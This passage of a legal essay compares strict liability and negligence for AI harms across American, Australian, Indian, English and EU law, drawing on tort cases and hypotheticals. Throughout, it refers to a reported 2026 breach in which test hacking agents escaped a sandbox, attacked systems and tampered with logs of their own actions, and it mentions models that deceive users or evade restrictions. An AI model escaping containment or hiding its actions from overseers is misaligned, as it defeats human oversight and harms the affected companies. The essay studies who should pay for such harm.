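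Testing a hacking agent easily meets the condition that the activity not be in common usage, but supplying agents to the public probably does not. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) explains that an activity is common if a large fraction of the community carries it on or if it is "pervasive within the community". A single company's gas pipes can count as common because they run everywhere, and an AI service with hundreds of millions of users might count for the same reason.

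The condition about risk is harder to meet. It assumes reasonable care by "all actors", which seems to include potential victims. A developer could argue that its agent would pose little risk to companies that kept their own systems properly secured.

Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for smaller AI accidents, considers this condition the key issue. He thinks the risk from advanced AI may remain "highly significant" even with care, and that courts should treat training and deploying such systems as abnormally dangerous. He concedes that this would significantly extend the law and is not the likely outcome if judges apply existing doctrine mechanically.

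Critics of the extension reply that blasting and wild animals are obviously dangerous, and that everyone agrees on the harm they can do. They add that experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and that none has happened. The breach of July 2026 weakens this reply as it applies to hacking, because that danger is no longer theoretical. It does not settle the argument about human extinction, on which Weil partly relies.

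Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies the six factors to a widely used program that predicts which patients need extra care and that favoured White patients over Black ones. She concludes that using it may be abnormally dangerous, and would remove common usage and location from the test to suit AI better. Her example shows how broad the category could become. A patient who misses out on care may suffer serious physical harm, but a hospital could audit the program for bias, a precaution that negligence law can require.

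### The leaking tank car in Indiana Harbor Belt

The best-known argument for preferring negligence comes from a lawsuit over a chemical spill near Chicago. On 2 January 1979, American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid, into a railway tank car in Louisiana. The car leaked in an Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad freight yard. According to the trial judge, Moran, 2,000 to 4,000 gallons spilled and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes temporarily. The state ordered the railroad to clean up the site, which cost nearly $1 million, and the railroad sued Cyanamid.

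Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, describes how the courts disagreed. Judge Moran held Cyanamid strictly liable, mainly because sending acrylonitrile through a residential area was inappropriate. He also rejected the argument that daily shipments made the activity common, reasoning that commonness depends on how many people take part and that very few companies ship acrylonitrile by the tank car.

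The federal appeals court reversed the trial judge in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (Posner, 1990). Judge Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, first asked whether care could eliminate the risk. If it can, negligence law already gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, so strict liability is unnecessary. If it cannot, strict liability may lead them to move the activity, change it or do less of it.

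His model case for strict liability was *Guille v Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd trampled the plants. Balloonists in those days couldn't control where they landed, however careful they were, but this one could have flown somewhere less crowded.

Acrylonitrile was different because it does not corrode a sound tank. Posner concluded that someone's carelessness had caused the leak, and that careful maintenance of the car would have made the danger negligible. Rerouting the chemical would not help much, since American railways meet in big cities and a detour could mean a longer journey on worse track. He also doubted that the railroad had sued the right party, because Cyanamid had shipped the chemical but not carried it.

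Much of this would help OpenAI. The failure of its monitoring suggests that a better system would have limited the damage. This evidence supports a negligence claim, but on Posner's reasoning it weakens a strict liability claim because it shows that care would have been effective. A claimant's lawyer would need to plead both claims and be careful about how hard to press either.

Posner's opinion also contains two points that would help the claimant. He accepted that strict liability might suit a corrosive chemical, since it can escape from a well-kept tank. An agent that looks for weaknesses in its sandbox is more like a corrosive chemical than like acrylonitrile. He also distinguished *Siegler v Kuhlman* (1972), where the explosion of a petrol tanker could have destroyed any evidence of negligence. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents tampered with the logs of their own actions.

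The later history of the case raises a problem for Posner's theory. The railroad went back to the trial court and asked for judgment in negligence, but the judge refused after Cyanamid produced some evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car. Sykes points out that even if somebody must have been careless, a victim can lose in negligence when several companies handled the thing and nobody can tell which was at fault. A victim could have the same difficulty if one company trained an AI agent, another hosted it and a third set its task.

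### The mink in Foster v Preston Mill

American law limits liability for unexpected harm differently from English law, as *Foster v Preston Mill* shows. In May 1951, a logging company began blasting a road through the hills about two and a quarter miles from B. W. Foster's mink ranch in Washington State. Mink were giving birth at the time, which makes the mothers very excitable. The ranch's mink were used to passing trains and highway traffic but not to explosions, and many mothers killed their kittens.

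The ranch manager told the company about the problem after the mink had killed 35 or 40 of their kittens. The company reduced its usual charge from about 20 sticks of explosive to 14 but kept blasting, because a delay would have disrupted its sawmill. The trial judge awarded Foster $1,953.68 for the kittens that died after this warning.

The state's Supreme Court reversed the award. Judge Hamley held that strict liability covers only harm from the risk that makes an activity ultrahazardous. Blasting is ultrahazardous because debris, ground tremors or shock waves may injure people or damage property, not because a distant rumble may upset nervous animals. The company knew what its blasting was doing by the time these kittens died, so the harm was foreseeable, but Foster still lost.

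Section 29 of the Third Restatement applies this limit to torts generally, so a defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct tortious. An American court asks why the law regards the activity as dangerous and whether the harm came from that danger, while an English court asks whether the defendant could have foreseen damage of that kind.

Suppose a court decides that testing a hacking agent is abnormally dangerous because the agent might break into other people's systems and damage them or the equipment they control. For a reason nobody could have foreseen, the agent escapes and ruins a factory's furnace. The factory should win, because its loss came from the risk that made the test abnormally dangerous. Suppose instead that the agent never gets out, but the test uses so much electricity that the local supply fails and a shop's frozen food spoils. The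 shop would have to prove negligence, because any large computing job could have caused the same power cut.

In a third case, the agent escapes and persuades a stranger online to stop taking his medicine. If hacking was what made the test dangerous, the rule does not cover his resulting illness. But Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, describes the dangerous activity as creating powerful intelligent systems that we do not understand. On that description, almost any harm from an agent's unexpected behaviour is within the risk, including many of the harms in Scenario 4.

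The broader description makes the claimant's case harder to prove. Under the Third Restatement, a claimant must show that the risk was foreseeable and highly significant, which is easier for break-ins than for whatever a poorly understood system might do. Henson treats AI's unpredictability as a reason for strict liability, as unpredictability was for early nuclear power. A judge could accept that and still ask which physical harms were foreseeable.

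In *Madsen v East Jordan Irrigation*, a similar mink case in Utah, the court refused compensation for a different reason, holding that the mother mink's own act had broken the chain of causation. The mink belonged to the victim and were not the source of the danger, so a developer could not easily make the same argument about its own agent.

### The limit to physical harm

Section 20 imposes strict liability only for physical harm, which the Third Restatement defines as injury to a person's body or damage to land or tangible belongings. The section does not cover pure economic loss.

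Soon after the Hugging Face breach, Porcaro (2026) wrote in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that the makers of advanced AI themselves describe a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. He sees this as a good reason to apply the doctrine, but admits that a claim would not be a "slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage rather than stolen data or financial loss.

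Whether lost data counts as physical damage is unsettled in America too, and courts have given conflicting answers in insurance disputes. In *American Guarantee v Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that a company whose computers lost their programming in a power cut had suffered physical damage. In *America Online v St Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. If courts follow the second decision, Hugging Face could not use section 20 to recover the cost of its investigation or of replacing stolen credentials, even if it satisfied every other part of the test. A claim would be much stronger if an agent had caused clear physical damage, such as by opening a dam or burning out a transformer.

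### How much of a dangerous activity people undertake

The main economic argument for strict liability concerns activities that are too dangerous even when done carefully. Suppose a test is worth $3 million to a developer. The developer takes every reasonable precaution, but a 1% chance remains that the agent will escape and do $400 million of harm. On average, the test costs other people $4 million, which is more than it is worth to the developer.

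Under a negligence rule, a careful developer pays no damages, so it runs the test and makes its $3 million. Under strict liability it would pay $4 million on average, so it cancels the test or looks for a safer way to learn the same thing. Economists call how much of an activity people do its activity level, as distinct from the care they take while doing it.

The table shows how strict liability would work if the facts changed. The result depends on who else benefits and whether the developer can pay. "Others' benefit" might arise if the test reveals security flaws that other companies then fix.

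| Case | Developer's gain | Others' benefit | Developer's average liability | Does it run the test? | Is the test worthwhile overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $3m | None | $4m | No | No |
| Other companies benefit | $3m | $2m | $4m | No | Yes |
| The state also pays a $2m subsidy | $5m | $2m | $4m | Yes | Yes |
| The developer has only $200m | $3m | None | $2m | Yes | No |

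Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with the original example. He writes that if he hits someone with his SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to ask similarly narrow questions about AI and not to examine the decision to train or deploy a system.

Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main basis of liability for AI, disagrees. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid said that if playing cricket on a ground creates a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would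 sympathise with a developer whose excuse was that nobody could have predicted or prevented what its model did.

His argument is convincing for a developer that releases a plainly dangerous model. Negligence seems less suited to judging one more test among hundreds, because the jury would need to know that this test was worth $3 million and carried a 1% risk. Only the developer is likely to have those figures, and it may never have worked them out. Strict liability gives it a reason to estimate them before it starts the test.

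Sykes adds that victims also make choices that affect the risk. If a rancher must pay for all the crops his cattle eat, the farmer next door has no reason to plant something else. The Third Restatement partly addresses this problem by reducing a careless victim's compensation, but courts cannot easily decide whether a victim should have run its business elsewhere or on a smaller scale. The problem may matter less in AI cases than on farms. Companies already have to protect their computers from human criminals, so they are unlikely to neglect security because an AI developer might compensate them.

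### Shavell's criticism of the common-usage test

If strict liability is useful because it discourages dangerous activities that are not worth the risk, exempting the common ones makes little sense. Shavell gives the example of a town where one person does something dangerous and holding him strictly liable would reduce accidents. If many of his neighbours take up the same activity, the danger grows, but American law stops holding any of them strictly liable.

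Shavell's main example is driving. Cars injure large numbers of pedestrians and cyclists, but drivers must pay only if they were careless. American courts have also treated storing petroleum, spraying pesticides, operating a dam and displaying fireworks as common, though not always consistently. Shavell found no earlier law behind the requirement that an activity be uncommon. He thinks the advisers who drafted the 1938 Restatement devised it, perhaps because it was a convenient way to limit strict liability.

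He also wrote in 2018 that only the United States limited strict liability in this way. That is no longer quite true, because the Privy Council in *Rubis* still required the activity to be specialised, although it cited him.

This legal test will protect AI developers more over time. Ramakrishnan expects models with highly dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, which will make it harder to call the activity uncommon. A company that tests a hacking agent in 2026 could face strict liability. A company that does the same ten years later, when thousands of others do too, might not, even though the danger to outsiders would be no lower.

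### Proof of fault

Porcaro makes the more practical argument that strict liability spares judges and juries from deciding what a reasonable developer would have done, which in a negligence case might require working through cutting-edge research. Weil adds that a victim suing for negligence must prove both that the developer was careless and that this carelessness caused the harm. If a developer skipped safety tests and its model then injured someone, the victim would have to show that the tests would have revealed the problem, which may be impossible with a system that nobody fully understands.

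Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law can adapt. Courts already let juries infer carelessness from some accidents, and he proposes that they do the same when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. The victim could then put the case to a jury without further evidence of fault. Judges have also relaxed the rules on causation when it is unusually hard to prove. In *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain type of accident more likely, and an accident of that type then happened, a court may find that the negligence caused it.

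Ramakrishnan also sees some value in making victims investigate. Claimants who have to prove fault will look for internal warnings and shortcuts, and publicity about what they find may deter a company more than the damages do. Strict liability gives claimants less reason to look, but he does not think this justifies making an injured person's case harder to prove.

Ramakrishnan suggests that strict liability could even encourage a developer to publish a model's weights. The victim must still show which model did the damage, and a downloaded copy may leave no records of its use, unlike a model that runs on the developer's own servers. In a negligence suit, by contrast, the developer would have to explain why it chose the riskier form of release.

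His proposals would remove much of Porcaro's concern if judges adopted them. Until they do, a victim with few resources is still better off under strict liability.

### Insolvency

A developer that cannot pay for a disaster has little financial reason to care how large it is. In the last row of the table of tests, a developer with $200 million runs a test that is not worth the risk, because the most it can lose is half the harm the test might cause.

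Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is better in these cases because a careful developer may owe nothing. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm, and who can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's average total cost under strict liability | Average total cost to everyone |
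|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic programme, which is cheapest for it. Under negligence, if it expects a court to excuse any developer that has the advanced programme, it chooses that one, because doing so costs it $50 million rather than $60 million. So far the example supports Ramakrishnan, but he also says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, which is by far the best for everyone else. That programme costs $200 million, twice what the developer would expect to lose if it took no precautions, so a purely self-interested company would not pay for it under either rule.

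Weil admits that the punitive damages he proposes for smaller accidents work only if such near misses are frequent. If there are 1,000 of them for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as anyone could insure, but if there are only ten, the damages will probably not be enough to deter the worst risks.

Henson would use insurance, following the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs nuclear accidents in America. Each nuclear operator must buy its own cover, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute up to a limit. Weil objects that a cap on liability makes sense only if the main purpose is to compensate victims. A company that knows the most it can lose has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Henson's scheme would still compensate victims of a large accident better than a judgment against a bankrupt developer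 would.

### Benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan's strongest objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, although they do not receive all the benefit they create. The second row of the table of tests gives an example in which a developer cancels a test that was worth running for this reason.

Ramakrishnan is most concerned about everyday decisions. If a developer must pay whenever someone misuses accurate information about a medicine's safe dose, it will train its model to refuse such questions far more often than is good for the public. Similarly, a model that helps doctors with diagnoses could save many lives and still sometimes suggest a plausible but wrong diagnosis. He thinks liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market.

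Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and have the state subsidise activities that benefit other people, as in the third row. This works in theory, but Ramakrishnan points out that a generously subsidised developer would still have a reason to make its model refuse the question about the medicine. Only a subsidy for answering that type of question would change the developer's decision, and no government could set one for every useful thing a general-purpose model can do.

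This is a good reason not to impose strict liability on everything a model says to its users, but a weaker reason to exempt tests of hacking agents. Such tests also benefit outsiders, but there are few enough of these tests, and they are large enough, for a government to fund the useful ones directly.

### Harm caused by misuse

Ramakrishnan also asks who should pay when a person deliberately misuses a model. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks hardly any court would hold the developer liable merely because the model taught well.

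American courts have generally refused to impose this form of strict liability on companies that sell dangerous things. In *Burkett v Freedom Arms* (1985), a case about a gun manufacturer, Oregon's Supreme Court said that the danger must come from the activity, not from misuse of the product. Posner's distinction between shipping a chemical and carrying it would also help a developer that only supplied a model to others. Porcaro, by contrast, would let a victim recover full damages from either the model's user or the company that hosted it.

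One compromise is to limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. The ability to attack a power grid autonomously surely would, but the ability to find flaws in complicated software is useful to both attackers and defenders, and the ability to find flaws in simple software is even more ordinary. He thinks a judge could distinguish these capabilities only by comparing their risks and benefits, as negligence law already does.

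None of this helps a developer whose own test goes wrong. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had not sold the agents to anyone and no customer misused them, so OpenAI was in the position of a blaster rather than a dynamite seller. A court could therefore hold developers strictly liable for dangerous tests and still require proof of negligence when a customer misuses a product.

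## What Australia, India, England and Europe use instead

American courts kept strict liability but dropped the requirement that something escape. The High Court of Australia instead absorbed the rule in *Rylands* into negligence in 1994. India's Supreme Court had already replaced the rule with a harsher one for hazardous industry. England still has the rule, but lawyers there expect negligence to decide most AI cases. The European Union relies on strict liability for defective products.

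### Australia: negligence with a duty nobody can delegate

General Jones, a food company, kept a large quantity of frozen vegetables in a building in Burnie, Tasmania, owned by the local port authority. The authority hired contractors to extend the building. Their welding set fire to nearby cartons of Isolite, an insulating material that burns fiercely once alight, and the fire ruined the vegetables. Like Rylands, the authority had left the work to contractors who were careless.

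The High Court held the authority liable in negligence rather than under the old strict liability rule. According to the case summary *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones Property Ltd*, the majority thought the rule was hard to interpret and apply, and noted that later decisions had steadily weakened it. They also believed that negligence had expanded so much since the 1860s that most claimants who could win under the rule would also win in negligence. The commentary *Strict Liability Restricted* concludes that this left the rule very little room, if any, to operate in Australia.

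The judges kept part of the old protection. Anyone who uses their control of premises to bring in something dangerous, or to carry on or allow a dangerous activity there, owes other people a duty of reasonable care. If the victim or the victim's property is lawfully outside those premises, the duty is also non-delegable, so the defendant must make sure that care is taken, and hiring a competent contractor is not enough. The port authority therefore had to pay for the welders' mistake.

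A claimant in Australia no longer has to show a non-natural use of land. The activity must still be dangerous enough that a reasonable person would take special precautions, given how likely and how serious an accident could be. The claimant must then prove that the defendant or a contractor failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a foreseeable type of loss. More dangerous activities require more care, and the majority accepted that the care required could amount "practically to a guarantee of safety".

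Suppose an Australian laboratory hires a security firm to build its sandbox, the firm leaves a connection open, and an agent gets out and damages a stranger's computers. The laboratory would probably have to pay even if it had chosen the firm carefully. A court might also hold that nobody should test a hacking agent on machines with any route to the internet, which would make most escapes look careless. But if the laboratory and its contractors took all reasonable care, and the agent found a way out that no expert had thought of, the victim would lose. Under *Rylands*, the victim could still win, provided the kind of damage was foreseeable.

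Even the non-delegable duty may be narrower than it sounds. vLex's *Case Note* (2008) reports that the New South Wales Court of Appeal rejected a general doctrine of "extra-hazardous" activities in *Transfield v Hall*, and describes this as a departure from *Burnie Port*. A state court cannot overrule the High Court, so the duty survives for dangerous things kept on premises. A claimant could find it harder to rely on that duty in a different kind of case, for instance if the developer ran its agent on rented machines around the world.

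In *Transco*, the House of Lords considered following Australia but decided against it. Lord Bingham thought there were still some cases, however few, in which it was just to make a defendant pay without proof of fault. The Australian majority's belief that most claimants would win in negligence anyway is least convincing where the defendant holds the evidence.

### India: absolute liability for hazardous industry

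In December 1985, oleum, a fuming form of sulphuric acid, leaked from a Shriram factory in Delhi. The leak killed one person. It also caused panic, because gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal had killed thousands a year earlier. M.C. Mehta, a lawyer, had already asked the Supreme Court to close Shriram's units as a danger to the community. After the leak, a legal aid board and the Delhi Bar Association asked the court to award compensation to the victims, according to InforMEA's *M.C. Mehta & Anr v. Union of India & Ors* (1986).

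In the Supreme Court of India's *M.C. Mehta and Anr. vs. Union of India & Ors* (1986), Chief Justice Bhagwati refused to let the nineteenth-century English rule in *Rylands* limit the liability of modern industry. He held that an enterprise engaged in a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity must compensate everyone harmed by an accident in its operation. This liability is "not subject to any of the exceptions" to the *Rylands* rule (quoted in Legal Wires' *Case Study*, 2022), so a defendant cannot escape it by blaming a stranger or an act of God. The Chief Justice reasoned that only the enterprise has the resources to discover and guard against the hazards, and that a company that profits from a dangerous activity should treat the cost of accidents as an overhead. He added that larger and richer enterprises should pay more, so that the award deters them.

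The court did not award compensation, but left the victims to sue in the lower courts. In 1991, in a case about the Bhopal settlement, another Chief Justice said that the rule had therefore been unnecessary to the decision and was not binding. The Supreme Court resolved the doubt in 1996, in a case about chemical factories that had left toxic sludge around a village in Rajasthan. InforMEA notes that the judges endorsed absolute liability as suited to conditions in India, along with the principle that polluters should pay to prevent or repair the damage they do.

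Indian courts have also imposed strict liability outside the chemical industry. In *M.P. Electricity Board v Shail Kumari* (2002), a man cycling home rode over a live wire and died. The electricity board argued that someone stealing power had put the wire there. The Supreme Court held the board liable anyway, because a supplier of something so dangerous has to prevent such accidents. A developer whose model had been stolen could use the stranger defence in England, but probably not in India if its work counted as hazardous.

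India's Parliament has enacted a narrower form of no-fault liability than the courts created. The Public Liability Insurance Act 1991 requires businesses that handle hazardous substances to insure against accidents and pay victims modest fixed sums without proof of fault. The Act defines those substances by their chemical properties and quantities, so it cannot cover an AI model, and a person harmed by an agent would have to rely on the judge-made rule.

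No Indian court appears to have applied that rule to software. Its wording is broad enough to cover software, since it refers to an activity and an accident and doesn't mention a substance, land or an escape. Because no escape is needed, Norah Read would have had a claim, and so might a contractor whose files an agent wiped inside the developer's own network. The obstacle is that the activity must be "hazardous". Bhagwati was concerned with factories that threaten the life and health of their workers and neighbours. An agent that could shut down a hospital or a power grid poses that sort of threat, but one that can only corrupt a company's files may not. Scenario 4, in which a customer's agent does ordinary office work, looks even less like hazardous industry.

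It is also unclear whether the Indian rule requires a foreseeable kind of damage. English courts did not clearly impose this limit until *Cambridge Water*, seven years after *M.C. Mehta*, so Bhagwati could not have had that decision in mind when he removed the exceptions to *Rylands*. A developer could argue that the limit still applies because foreseeability is part of the ordinary law of damages, not an exception to *Rylands*. The argument against the limit is stronger, because Bhagwati relied on the enterprise's ability to discover hazards, and the limit can reward a company that does not look for them. If Indian judges reject the limit, India's system will be the only one of these four that could make a developer pay for an unforeseeable harm caused by a model it never released.

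### England: the Taskforce's statement on AI harms

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its statement on AI harms in July 2026. The statement is not binding, but lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expect it to influence the courts. It covers harm that nobody caused deliberately, and its main conclusion is that English law can deal with such harm without a new liability system for AI, mostly through contract and, where the parties have no contract, through negligence.

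The rule in *Rylands* seems to have no place in this scheme. 5RB, the barristers' chambers of one of the statement's authors, does not list the rule among the subjects covered, and none of the law firms' published summaries mentions it. According to A&O Shearman, people who develop, deploy or operate AI are generally not liable to strangers without negligence or deliberate fault, except for defective physical products. Read literally, that excludes a *Rylands* claim, although the Privy Council had defended the rule only four months earlier and a claimant could still plead it.

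The Taskforce defines AI as technology that is autonomous. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Liability depends heavily on what the system could do and how closely someone was supervising it, or should have been. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*, which discusses the statement alongside the Hugging Face breach, predicts that judges will not be impressed by the argument that "the AI did it".

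The exception for unforeseeable acts could still help developers a good deal. If an agent escaped a well-built sandbox by a method that no security researcher had ever described, and then deleted a neighbouring company's files, the novelty of the escape would be no defence to a *Rylands* claim. In negligence, however, the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen such an act. The victim would reply that the relevant act was breaking into computers, which is foreseeable, but would still have to show that the developer had been careless. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce itself accepts that courts may struggle to impose liability for the most autonomous systems unless the law develops.

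A developer's duties also depend on what it makes. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, writes that the developer of a narrowly targeted application, such as a tool for reading medical scans, is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others build on, is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A company that releases a model for almost every purpose may therefore face less risk of liability than one that releases it for a single purpose. This difference makes some sense when a customer uses the model in a strange way, but it is irrelevant in Scenario 1, because a developer that runs its own hacking test has chosen the use itself.

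The Taskforce compares deliberate misuse of a model to a stabbing, for which the knife's maker is not normally liable. It thinks a developer could be liable if its model was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, but expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because one misused model could do far more widespread damage than a knife.

The Taskforce would normally test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. The final version of its statement adds that this test may not apply where several careless parties contributed to a single harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a material contribution from each party may then be enough. If badly contained agents from two laboratories together crashed a company's servers, the company might not have to prove that either laboratory's agents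 could have done so alone. It might also cite *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), in which workers had developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose fibres were responsible, and the House of Lords let the workers recover from employers who had materially increased the risk. Courts have so far confined that exception to personal injury. Under both approaches, the claimant must first prove carelessness.

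England has non-delegable duties too, but they mostly protect people who already have a relationship with the defendant. A hospital that uses another company's diagnostic AI could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool, even if the hospital took all reasonable care. A stranger whose computers an agent attacks has no such relationship. *Honeywill v Larkin* (1934) held a company liable for a theatre fire started by its contractors' magnesium flash, on reasoning much like that in *Burnie Port*. In *Biffa v Maschinenfabrik* (2008), the Court of Appeal limited that principle to activities that are exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take.

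The UK Human Rights Blog suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent in the Hugging Face breach if it could not reasonably have known about the flaw in its own software that let the agents escape. It says it is troubling that OpenAI seems to have underestimated its models, and predicts that later developers will find the same excuse harder to use. The Taskforce, as quoted by Freshfields, concludes that when nobody has been careless, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", meaning the victim bears it.

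The exception for products comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective goods. The Act applies to AI built into a physical product, such as a robot, but probably not to software on its own. In July 2025 the Law Commission announced a review of the Act, including its treatment of software, and the review was still under way when the Taskforce published its statement a year later.

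### Europe: software as a product

The European Union has already made the change that the Law Commission is considering. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December). Models released before then stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. A developer that substantially modifies an older model after that date may bring it under the new rules.

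The European Union says in the recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, that AI systems are products whether people run them on their own devices or use them over the internet. Information, including "mere source code", is not a product. A developer might argue that a file of weights is only information, but that argument would be less convincing once somebody runs the file as part of a working system. Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker supplies it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

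The Directive does not require an escape or an unusual activity, so it covers much of Scenario 4. A claimant must show that the product lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability for an otherwise unsafe product by adding a warning. If it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it should remain liable for harm which that behaviour causes. It also cannot reduce its liability because a hacker exploited the defect. In England, a developer could cite both how unexpected the behaviour was and the hacker's intervention in its defence.

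The main limit is that only human beings can claim. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. They cannot claim for property they use only for work, or for data they use for work even in part. If a faulty agent ruins a laptop that a freelance photographer uses both for work and at home, she can claim for the laptop and her lost holiday pictures but not for her clients' photographs.

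The Directive would therefore not help Hugging Face or the hospital with the deleted records. It also excludes invasions of privacy and pure economic loss, so it would not help a user whose agent had signed an expensive sponsorship deal. The injured warehouse worker in the invented outbreak would have a clearer claim under the Directive than in England, but only if the agent was a product on the market.

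### Easier proof

Claimants under the Directive must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but they get more help with this than in an ordinary negligence claim.

- Disclosure: once a claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
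- Safety rules and malfunctions: the court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that type of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A product that lacks the logging equipment required by law breaks such a rule.
- Typical damage: if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the link.
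- Complexity: if the claimant would face excessive difficulty even after disclosure, it is enough to show that a defect, or the link, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. They help victims most when a released agent behaves in a way its developer cannot explain. In England the victim would have to find the careless decision that led to the behaviour, whereas in Europe the developer may have to prove that its product was safe.

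### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence resembles the requirement in *Cambridge Water* that the kind of damage be foreseeable, but it concerns the defect rather than the harm. Even when every other requirement is met, the two rules can lead to opposite results, as the table shows.

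| What happened | Under *Cambridge Water* | Under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has a known tendency to ignore instructions, and this injures someone in a way nobody had imagined | The developer is not liable if the injury is new in kind | The developer is liable, since the defect was known |
| A flaw that no test could have revealed makes an agent overheat a boiler and start a house fire | The developer is liable, since damage by fire is foreseeable | The developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have found the flaw |

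The European defence is harder to use in most other respects. The manufacturer has to prove it, and is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer is not excused because it failed to keep up with published research. The relevant period also lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example by supplying updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers in 2028 could not rely on what scientists knew when it launched the model in 2027.

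The defence may not protect developers who know about a type of flaw but cannot find it in a particular model. An English decision on the 1985 directive, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), dealt with patients who had caught hepatitis C from infected blood. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The High Court held that the defence failed because the risk was known. AI developers similarly know that models sometimes deceive users or evade restrictions, but have no reliable way to rule this out before release. If European judges take the same view, the defence would mostly not cover failures that alignment researchers have already described, even where no test could have caught them.

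Member states may also withdraw the defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the old directive, and the new directive lets countries keep such exclusions. They may introduce new exclusions for specific categories of product, which could in principle include advanced AI, if these serve the public interest and are proportionate.

### Models that never reach the market

The Directive is weakest when a model breaks out during testing, before any customer has used it, which is also where *Rylands* is most promising. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and this would usually be true of such a model. In the Hugging Face breach, an unreleased research prototype led the attack.

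A claimant could argue that testing the model put it into service. Putting a product into service means its first use in the European Union in the course of a commercial activity, and the definition of a manufacturer includes a business that makes something for its own use. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital had made its own fluid for flushing donated kidneys, and the fluid ruined one. The European Court of Justice held that the old directive applied even though the fluid had never left the hospital's control. But the hospital was treating a patient, while a laboratory that tests a model is still deciding whether it is fit to use. The argument would be stronger if a company were already using the model to write the company's code. It would fail for a test in California, because that is not a use in the European Union.

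If the model then copied itself to a computer in Paris, the developer could argue that it never put the model on the market, because it had not supplied the copy to anyone. The recitals also excuse a manufacturer if another person caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. This excuse would cover theft of the weights but not a model's own escape, because a model is not a legal person. The developer would probably not need it, since it could rely on the first argument.

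In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that might have helped the businesses that product law leaves out, because it was not limited to consumers. It would have covered harm caused by an AI system's output or by its failure to produce one. But the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, describes the proposal as fault-based. It would have made carelessness easier to prove, but would not have made anyone liable for an accident that care could not have prevented. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

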